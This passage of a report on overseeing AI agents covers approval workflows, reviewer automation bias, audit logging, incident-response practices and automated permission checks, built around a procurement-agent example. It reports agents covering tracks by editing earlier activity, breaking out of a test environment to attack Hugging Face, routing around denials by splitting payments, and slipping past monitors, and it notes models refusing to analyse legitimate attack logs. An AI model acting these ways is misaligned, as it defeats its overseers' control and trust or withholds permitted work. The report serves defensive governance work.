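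Dayos goes further by barring its IT agent from the highest-stakes tasks, such as security changes. The company told IMDA that these are too risky for agents at their current maturity, and that it will reconsider as safeguards improve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise recommends that some actions never be allowed. The manufacturer would do best to use a flight plan for repetitive work with a limited possible loss, require fresh approval for the few high-stakes actions, and ban any action whose request no reviewer could judge properly in time.

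### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. By default, the agent needs approval for each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

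Anthropic attributes the figures to people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may give the agent harder work that needs more correction, as the company acknowledges, or they may be tired of the requests. Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also don't show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

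In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, which covers more kinds of work, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, where mistakes are hardest to foresee.

These percentages are rough. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound, though it also can't see reviews in customers' own systems. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it, which a finance employee can't do with a payment. The data cover only one company's models and date from late 2025 and early 2026.

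Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This conclusion suits its business, because it sells agents. Its figures show that many users stop approving each step when they can, but they do not measure whether those users suffer more or less harm as a result.

Users approve 93% of agents' permission prompts, according to *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. A high approval rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that reviewers are careless, and the rejection rates that IMDA recommends tracking are ambiguous in the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that treats repeated approval as a preference for fewer checks may therefore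 be adapting to users' fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action (some reports had both problems). The reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

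Software can also make some of these decisions. Simon Willison considers automated approval better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still misses some harmful actions.

### What reviewers miss

Even a person who isn't tired may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, especially after it has worked well for a while. Research on this problem long predates AI agents. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the rare failures while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

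In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and couldn't guarantee correct code.

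Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or about 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so the manufacturer would learn little by asking its finance employee how sure they were about a payment.

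An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect immediately followed a task with an obvious failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These samples are small. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A finance employee who has just found a false invoice might check the next one carefully, then become less careful after a few correct ones.

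If the finance employee also caught 39% of hidden errors, and 1% of the agent's drafts contained a serious one, approval would reduce the share of bad payments from 1% to about 0.6%. The laboratory figure can't be applied directly to an accounts department, where an experienced employee may catch more errors because they know the suppliers well. But real reviewers may also catch fewer, since the study's participants saw faulty code in four of six tasks and so had more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent is right 99 times out of 100.

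Better interfaces don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), from Microsoft Research, tested an interface that showed an overview with details available on request, as reviewers had said they wanted. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements did not become meaningfully more accurate. An operator that measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered the design a clear success.

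### What makes an approval meaningful

Reviewers need enough time to find problems that aren't obvious. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers notice more. But very fast approval is a clear warning sign, which is why IMDA recommends tracking response times. If the finance employee releases 60 payments in five minutes, each gets five seconds, which is hardly enough to read the supplier's name and the amount.

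A request for approval must contain enough information for the user to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" leaves users to guess what they are approving, while the text of a command usually helps only technical people. Even experts can't judge a command that runs a script unless they know what the script contains. Tencent's coding agent therefore adds a plain-language explanation, for example that a complicated command will copy a database without changing it. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, since long logs are hard to digest.

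An explanation written by the agent is still weak evidence. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and instructions injected into an email can influence what the model writes. The finance employee's screen should therefore take the bank account, contract price and delivery date directly from the company's records and highlight differences from the last payment to the same supplier. If the agent writes "account verified" beside a new account number, the employee should see that the number has changed and the date of the phone call that confirmed the change.

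Reviewers may also need to see the options the agent rejected. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that use websites with manipulative designs. Four participants admitted they had looked only at the product the agent chose and had overlooked manipulation applied to other products, such as claims of scarcity. If the manufacturer asks an agent to recommend a new valve supplier, the buyer should see which suppliers the agent rejected and why.

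Competence in the task matters more than familiarity with agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in the programming language resolved 16.7% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The percentages are uncertain because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A course on how the procurement agent works would therefore be a poor substitute for knowing how supplier fraud works. To keep that knowledge fresh, the finance employee could process a few invoices each week without the agent.

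Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to refuse. An employee whose manager complains about every late payment will learn to approve doubtful ones. IMDA suggests that reviewers give written reasons before they approve or reject high-risk actions. If only refusals required reasons, approving would be easier. IMDA also wants systems to deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. If the finance employee is on holiday, the payment should wait for a colleague with the same authority.

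A refusal must also cover the purpose of the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. This is useful if the agent can finish its task without a confidential file, but not if the reviewer objected to the task itself. Suppose the finance employee rejects an $8,000 payment because the valves haven't arrived. The agent could then draft two $4,000 payments, each within its limit. The payment system should block the invoice until a person reopens it.

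The manufacturer can test this by adding a few false invoices to the queue, with accounts that can't receive real money, and counting how many the employee catches. That count is a much clearer measure than the overall approval rate. If most of the false invoices get through, the manufacturer should first reduce the number of requests and improve the screen, because a replacement couldn't do the job under the same conditions either.

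## Accountability from design to retirement

If a false invoice gets past the finance employee, the manufacturer has to find out which decisions let it through. The employee's approval was only the last of them. Before that, people chose the procurement agent's tools, tested it, and approved the update that changed its model. In practice, these people are accountable for the agent only if the manufacturer can name them and show what each of them knew at the time.

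### An owner and a record at each stage

The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work between the manufacturer and the software company that built the agent.

| Stage | Record | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The agent's purpose, its permissions and the actions it must never take | Purchasing manager |
| Testing | Test cases, known failures and the exact versions tested | Software company's test lead |
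| Release | The decision to start and the risks that remain | Finance director |
| Operation | Actions, approvals and refusals | Purchasing manager |
| Change of model or tools | Old and new versions, and the results of repeated tests | Manufacturer's security officer, after notice from the software company |
| Incident | A timeline, the evidence and the time of each notification | Security officer |
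| Retirement | Proof that the agent's credentials no longer work | Security officer |

Each of these people needs an entry in the register and the authority to stop the agent. If the purchasing manager leaves, someone must take over the entry that day, or the agent will have no owner while it keeps drafting payments.

The manufacturer should settle much of this before anything goes wrong. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told a NIST workshop in May that organisations should list every identity and key a system uses, map where its data goes and write down how it fails. He also wants them to decide in advance what they can isolate without stopping production, and to work out what they would lose by doing nothing. For the procurement agent, cutting off the payment tool causes little disruption because staff can pay urgent invoices by hand. If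 the security officer already knows this at nine in the morning, they can act without spending an hour looking for someone to ask.

Model changes are easy to lose track of. If the software company replaces the model on Tuesday night, a different system handles Wednesday's payments under the same name. Unless the log records the model version, nobody can tell whether an error that began on Wednesday came from the new model or from a new kind of invoice.

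Retirement takes more than switching off the program, because the agent's credentials can outlast it. The security officer could proceed as follows:

1. Turn off the schedules and mailbox rules that start the agent.
2. Disable its entry in the register, so that the authorisation server issues no new tokens, and revoke its refresh tokens.
3. Revoke its certificate and close its accounts in the email, contract and payment systems.
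4. Cancel its keys at outside services such as the currency converter, which have no connection to the manufacturer's register.
5. Archive the logs, and delete the agent's saved notes and its copies of contracts.
6. Try each old credential and record that it fails.

A ten-minute token may keep working until it expires if the receiving system checks only its signature and expiry time, so the test should come after the token has expired. The test takes a few minutes, and a similar one might have found the unrevoked key behind the October attack on LiteLLM.

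### What a useful log holds

For every action, the log should record who asked for it, which agent carried it out, under what authority, with which tool and with what result. An entry for one of the procurement agent's payments might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Purchasing manager, in a request at 8:58 to process the morning's invoices |
| Which agent? | Procurement agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
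| Under what authority? | Token valid from 9:00 to 9:10, for drafts of up to $5,000 |
| Which tool? | Payment tool, called at 9:04:12 for $3,200 to the valve supplier's account on file |
| What result? | Draft created; finance employee released it at 11:20 |

The log should also include requests that the system refused. National Law Review reports that NIST, the NSA and CISA, in their practices for incidents during training and evaluation, want organisations to preserve rejected actions and tool calls where an investigation needs them. Ten refused attempts to open the payroll files do no damage, but they are a good reason to investigate the agent before an attempt succeeds.

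In August, CISA published a general guide to logging for US federal agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that a log can be useless in an incident if it arrives late, lacks details, has unreliable timestamps or consists of summaries. If the procurement agent's clock runs three minutes slow, a payment it drafted two minutes after reading a fraudulent email will appear in the log before the email. An investigator could then wrongly rule out the email as the cause.

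Because storage costs money, CISA distinguishes three kinds of data: data that analysts must be able to search immediately, data they can retrieve more slowly, and evidence that nobody may change. Federal agencies keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The manufacturer may need its payment records for longer, since a supplier can dispute an invoice well after that. CISA also treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not an authoritative record of events, so the evidence of what the agent did is the underlying log entries rather than the agent's own summary.

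A detailed log also attracts thieves. MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's May workshop saw a conflict between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The manufacturer could store full emails and bank details in a separate encrypted archive that few people can open, and put only a hash of each document in the everyday log. An investigator could then use the hash to confirm that the archived email is the one the agent read.

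### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested advanced agents on a cyber security task, deliberately giving them internet access with some safeguards switched off. It found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs but no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes one agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone pointed out the malware, the agent "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless". It did this on a public website, but an agent that can write to its own audit log could do the same there.

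A separate program should therefore write the log. The gateway between the agent and its tools can record each request before passing it on, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it. If someone alters the amount in the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the gateway should also send the newest hash to an independent system every hour. An auditor can then detect any change to entries written before the gateway sent its latest hash. The auditor can also compare the log with the payment system's records.

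Software that reads the logs also needs protection. Many companies have a second model read the first one's output to look for suspicious behaviour. The three US bodies advise organisations to treat that output as possibly containing exploits aimed at the monitor. If the fraudster's email includes the sentence "security has already reviewed this payment", that claim may reach the monitoring model through the log.

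### Why a complete log may not explain an action

Suppose the log shows that the procurement agent read a supplier's email at 9:02 and changed the supplier's bank account at 9:04. The sequence suggests that the email caused the change, but the agent may have taken the new number from an old contract it had opened at 9:01. The model's written reasoning is too unreliable to establish which source the agent used.

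Investigators of ordinary software would repeat the same steps to see whether the fault returns. ExecutiveGov, reporting on NIST's workshop, notes that this is harder with AI systems because their outputs vary. The security officer can still learn something by repeating the steps many times on a disconnected copy of the system. If the agent changes the account in 14 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email almost certainly contributed. A single change with the email and none without it would be very weak evidence. These tests also need the original context and model version, which the model's developer may have withdrawn.

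Motives are even harder to establish. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report on the July attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Carreira had unusually good records, and his reading fits OpenAI's statement that the models were trying to solve the evaluation problem, but it is still an inference from what the agents did. Fortune goes further and claims that the AI didn't know it was hacking, which nobody could establish from any log.

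Records may also have gaps that no single organisation can see. According to The Record, the first accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face described materially different routes for the same attack. Each company knew its own systems best, and logs from both were required to reconstruct the attack accurately.

### The incident practices of October 2026

The ten practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover an incident from preparation to public disclosure. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA was thinking particularly of "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The manufacturer could still use most of the practices.

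| Stage | Practice | Example of what it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | A policy on how to respond to set scenarios, which software enforces |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Severity scores, drills and a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | "Canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
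| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Simulated attacks on the monitoring software |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Time-stamped logs, with people verifying the key facts |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stopping the agent automatically and pausing similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replaying the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
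| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Sharing timelines and transcripts with their response teams |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Legally required reports, then voluntary details about the agent |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publishing details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Some of these practices differ from ordinary incident response. If investigators use a model to analyse the evidence, the practices recommend cross-checking with models from outside the family that caused the incident, which should reduce the risk of shared blind spots. If developers penalise a model during training only when a monitor catches it breaking out, they may teach it to break out in ways the monitor misses. The three bodies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

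All ten practices focus on control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to. NIST and its partners give unauthorised financial transactions as one example, but exclude actions caused by prompt injection.

This distinction is useful after an incident, because an agent that exceeds its task needs a different remedy from one that obeys a fraudster. It is much less useful during the incident. When the security officer sees an unexplained change of bank account at 9:06, nobody knows whether an email prompted it. In either case, the officer should stop the agent, preserve the evidence and revoke the agent's credentials, and decide later whether the event meets the definition.

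Prompt injection falls under ordinary guidance on cyber incidents, mainly NIST's Special Publication 800-61, which NIST plans to revise. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cyber security incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would suit cases such as an agent switching off security updates to keep a system running, which involves no attacker and may break no rule. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. It has set no deadlines for these changes.

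A standard format for reporting near misses would help too. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review proposes that each record include the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and what effects followed. A manufacturer that caught its agent trying to open payroll files could then compare the event with similar ones elsewhere, instead of writing a report that would probably never leave its security office.

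### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI developed the models in the July attack, built the agents and operated them. It didn't have to request logs from a supplier or argue over a contract, so the case is a fairly easy test of accountability, but it still went badly. Most of the dates below come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave in August.

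| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an OpenAI test environment reach the internet, and an internal team notices |
| 4 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI revokes credentials and deletes the agents' messages to each other |
| 11 July | The weekend attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI contacts it, unaware that its own agents were responsible |
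| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learns that it already has, because the attackers used them |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement |

Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. In its disclosure, which the AI Incident Database quotes, Hugging Face says it detected and responded to the attack "earlier this week", so detection and response took at most a few days. OpenAI's team had noticed agents on the internet 46 days before the attack began. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs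 and failed to act on them.

The failure in May was more about responsibility than monitoring. Somebody saw the agents cross a boundary, but this didn't lead to a decision to stop. The July outage gave OpenAI another chance. It removed the agents' messages, which made sense as containment, but practice 5 calls for responders to preserve a copy before they delete anything. OpenAI's technical report says the company plans to centralise and strengthen its incident response, and that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made it more important that someone was watching.

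Tom's Hardware puts the delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days. By Willison's dates, the two companies made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and the public learned of it on the tenth day. On either count, the connection owed much to coincidence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* accurately summarises OpenAI's July statement, which said that each company detected activity on its own side and the two teams then connected. But this makes the exchange sound more orderly than OpenAI's later account, in which OpenAI learned of its own part from Hugging Face's reply.

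Better agent identities would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. An agent using stolen credentials doesn't reveal who launched it, so the victim sees only the credentials' rightful owner. But the operator could use agent identities to search its own records for every outside system its agents contacted. OpenAI later brought in outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its account of what the models did at both companies and to other third parties (OpenAI, 2026).

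Potential victims also need to prepare. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Before an incident, the manufacturer should find out whether its usual tools will process such logs and whether it may send confidential logs to an outside company.

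The delay at Hugging Face was short by comparison. Transformer found that in every case known by early August, people took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour, and in some cases weeks or months. Another 2026 incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) puts the delay in notifying Australia at 84 days. Such a delay can include both the time before anyone noticed and the time when somebody knew but kept quiet. Better monitoring shortens only the time before discovery. To shorten the rest, an organisation needs a deadline for notification and a person responsible for meeting it.

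### Do the practices leave out the victims?

Ariel Parnes, co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the October practices address developers and leave affected outsiders exposed. He has a commercial interest in organisations preparing for such attacks, but the long wait in the Australian case partly supports his objection.

The objection is too strong as a description of the document. Practice 8 covers notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include organisations whose exposed credentials the agents used. The practice also covers sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams, which would have helped when the two companies' accounts differed. Practice 2 provides a channel for outsiders to report an incident to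 the developer, and practice 9 covers notifying government.

But these duties are voluntary and fall on the organisation that ran the agent. National Law Review's summary of the reporting practices gives no specific deadline for telling a victim. A hospital or government portal that an agent has entered therefore depends on that organisation to notice the intrusion, identify the victim and choose to tell them. Parnes is right that outsiders need their own preparations, since Hugging Face would have fared much worse in July if it had waited for OpenAI.

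### How duties divide among the companies

The manufacturer's agent involves three main parties, and each of them controls something that the others can't change.

| | Model developer | Agent developer (the software company) | Operator (the manufacturer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tests the model and discloses its known weaknesses | Chooses tools, builds in limits and logging | Decides what work the agent does and what it can access |
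| During use | Gives notice before it changes or withdraws a model | Fixes faults and gives notice of changed components | Reviews logs and approves high-stakes actions |
| After an incident | Preserves the records it holds | Finds out which component failed | Stops the agent, notifies those affected and makes legal reports |

Each party should broadly be responsible for what it controls. Suppose a fraudster's email leads a manufacturer's agent to change a supplier's bank account details, and the manufacturer loses $40,000. The model developer could have made the model harder to fool. The software company gave the agent a tool for editing supplier records, and the manufacturer left it switched on although the agent never needed it. The manufacturer could have prevented the loss most easily, so it has a weak case for blaming the others. Its case would be much stronger if the software company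 had added the tool in an update without telling it.

The company that needs evidence may not have it. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records and control the repairs. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to cover audit rights, incident notification and evidence preservation. The manufacturer has to negotiate these terms before it signs, because after a loss each supplier's lawyers will have reasons to share as little as possible.

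### What the law enforces

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duties on logs, but they apply only to high-risk systems and only once those rules take effect. Such systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider (roughly the developer) and the deployer (the Act's term for an operator) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for the most severe. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher of the two is the limit.

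An operator can also become a provider under the Act if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. The procurement agent probably isn't high-risk, so the manufacturer would keep the agent's logs to protect itself. A company that adapted the agent to rank job applicants would have very different duties.

European data protection law already applies to agents. If the procurement agent sends payroll data to a stranger, the manufacturer must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

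The United States has a similar deadline in law, but it isn't yet in force. The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act would require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* says that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks estimates that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The proposed rule would also require them to keep related records for two years, and CISA could enforce it through subpoenas and the courts.

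Congress is considering narrower measures for AI. One Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. Senator Edward Markey introduced another in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major incidents but have no regulatory power.

Reports under the 2022 law go to CISA, so a company could meet its deadline without telling the organisation its agent had entered. The manufacturer can close part of that gap by contract. It could require the software company to report any suspected incident within 24 hours of the first sign of trouble, and accept the same duty towards its own suppliers.

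## What the controls cost in speed and autonomy

Nearly every control described so far slows an agent down, stops it from doing something or takes engineers time to build and maintain. The most visible drawback is the delay while the agent or its user waits for a check. Some tasks also go unfinished because the agent can't do what they require. The company may also lose flexibility, although it probably bought the agent to avoid specifying every step. For example, a fixed list of three permitted tools adds no delay, but the procurement agent will stop at the first invoice that needs a fourth.

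### Delay in a run of 200 tool calls

Suppose the procurement agent makes 200 tool calls while clearing a backlog of invoices. Assume a software policy check takes 20 milliseconds and a human review takes 30 seconds.

| Control | Calls checked | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check on every call | 200 | 4 seconds |
| Human review of every call | 200 | 100 minutes |
| Human review of the riskiest 5% | 10 | 5 minutes |

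Reviewing only ten of the 200 calls saves 95 minutes, but it is useful only if the harmful calls are among the ten. Suppose four of the 200 would do harm. Ten calls picked at random would include an average of 0.2 harmful calls, so the finance employee would usually spend the five minutes on harmless ones. A good ranking might put three of the four harmful calls in the top ten. If the fourth ranks 60th, the employee would have to review 60 calls to catch it, which takes half an hour, and nobody knows beforehand where it ranks.

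The example also assumes that a reviewer is always ready. If the employee takes six minutes to notice each request, ten reviews delay the run by more than an hour. This is why Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that users who must approve every action can't start a large task and walk away. Real runs can also be much longer. The 52 coding sessions collected for *Aegis OS* (2026) averaged 540 tool calls, which would take four and a half hours to review at 30 seconds each.

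### Tasks that agents fail to finish

Limits enforced by software add little delay, but they can block something the agent needs. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect on 12 coding agents. The researchers work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the tests. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times under each of three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, full internet access and permission to write files almost anywhere. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the agent to about 200 approved web domains and a few writable folders.

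Every agent did worse under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost per task rose by only 21%. When agents failed, they usually ran out of time or produced wrong solutions, often after building a workaround such as compiling a tool they couldn't download. They rarely gave up early.

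Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest policy, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without those rights, and to 65.1% with all the restrictions. If an agent already runs as an ordinary user, restricting its file and network access may therefore lower success only slightly more, at least for this kind of work. CaMeL caused a larger drop of 21.6 points, though on different tasks. Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks their restrictions would have stopped, so the study can't show whether the loss was worth it.

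### Engineering effort and lost flexibility

Developers often write security rules for a coding agent in an instruction file, but the model may not follow them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many of these rules Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, and human annotators' labels suggested the true share was lower. The controls can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains.

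The manufacturer would have the same difficulty with the rule "never pay for goods that haven't arrived". A list of permitted tools can't express it, so an engineer has to connect the payment system to the warehouse's delivery records and fix the connection whenever either system changes.

Isolation also takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an early design of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, in which the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so engineers moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now export its event logs, but this doesn't replace live monitoring.

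Lost flexibility is the hardest drawback to measure because it includes work that nobody attempts. If the procurement agent can't search the web, it won't discover that a supplier has recalled a batch of valves, and no log will record the omission.

### Sandboxes in place of requests

A sandbox can reduce this effort by making some approval requests unnecessary. If a command can change files in only one folder and can't reach the internet, there is less reason to ask a person about it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. If each of the 200 calls in the example had needed approval, the same reduction would leave 32 requests and 16 minutes of review.

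Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports a smaller gain. Its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and most of their remaining requests are for internet access. Both companies measured their own products and counted different things, so the figures don't show that one sandbox is better.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system in which agents need approval for some actions, depending on what those actions could change. Agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. They must ask before submitting any workflow or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. OpenAI applies a similar rule to network access when its staff use Codex, which can reach expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar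 ones.

*Aegis OS* proposes a design in which an agent works on a copy of the project and a person approves the result once, before it replaces the original. This reduced approval requests by 94% in 50 runs of 30 tool calls each. The runs followed a script, so they don't show how carefully a person would review one large change. The method also works only if the action can wait. The finance employee can review 40 draft payments together at four o'clock, but nobody can take back an email the agent has already sent to a supplier.

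### Automated approval

Software can also answer the remaining approval requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a separate model checks the riskier actions before they run. OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for Codex. Both can mistakenly let a harmful action through or block an acceptable one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

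*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests that had a clear goal but left the permitted scope or the level of risk vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the checking model, because they belonged to a category that auto mode allows by design. The model also did badly on the actions it checked. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the harder workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. An operator whose staff give agents vague instructions should still plan for a miss rate well above 17%.

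Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

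| Who measured it | Test | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real actions by its employees' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Ambiguous requests, only actions the model checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August | Dangerous commands also shown to testers | 11% | – |

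The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using the testers and auto mode together would have raised the catch rate from 89% to just 89.6%. This is strong evidence against relying on tired reviewers, but the testers were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. Yan's step-by-step reviewers, who had only 18 requests each, caught 60%.

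Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Anthropic commissioned outside companies to test auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the checks, so this test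 can't show that auto mode added much. Automated review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that the problem is solved.

OpenAI's own figures mostly concern convenience. It reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, which approves around 99% of the actions it examines. That approval rate is as ambiguous as a human reviewer's. A more useful finding is that Codex, which is given the reason for each refusal, goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

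### Whether controls allow more autonomy

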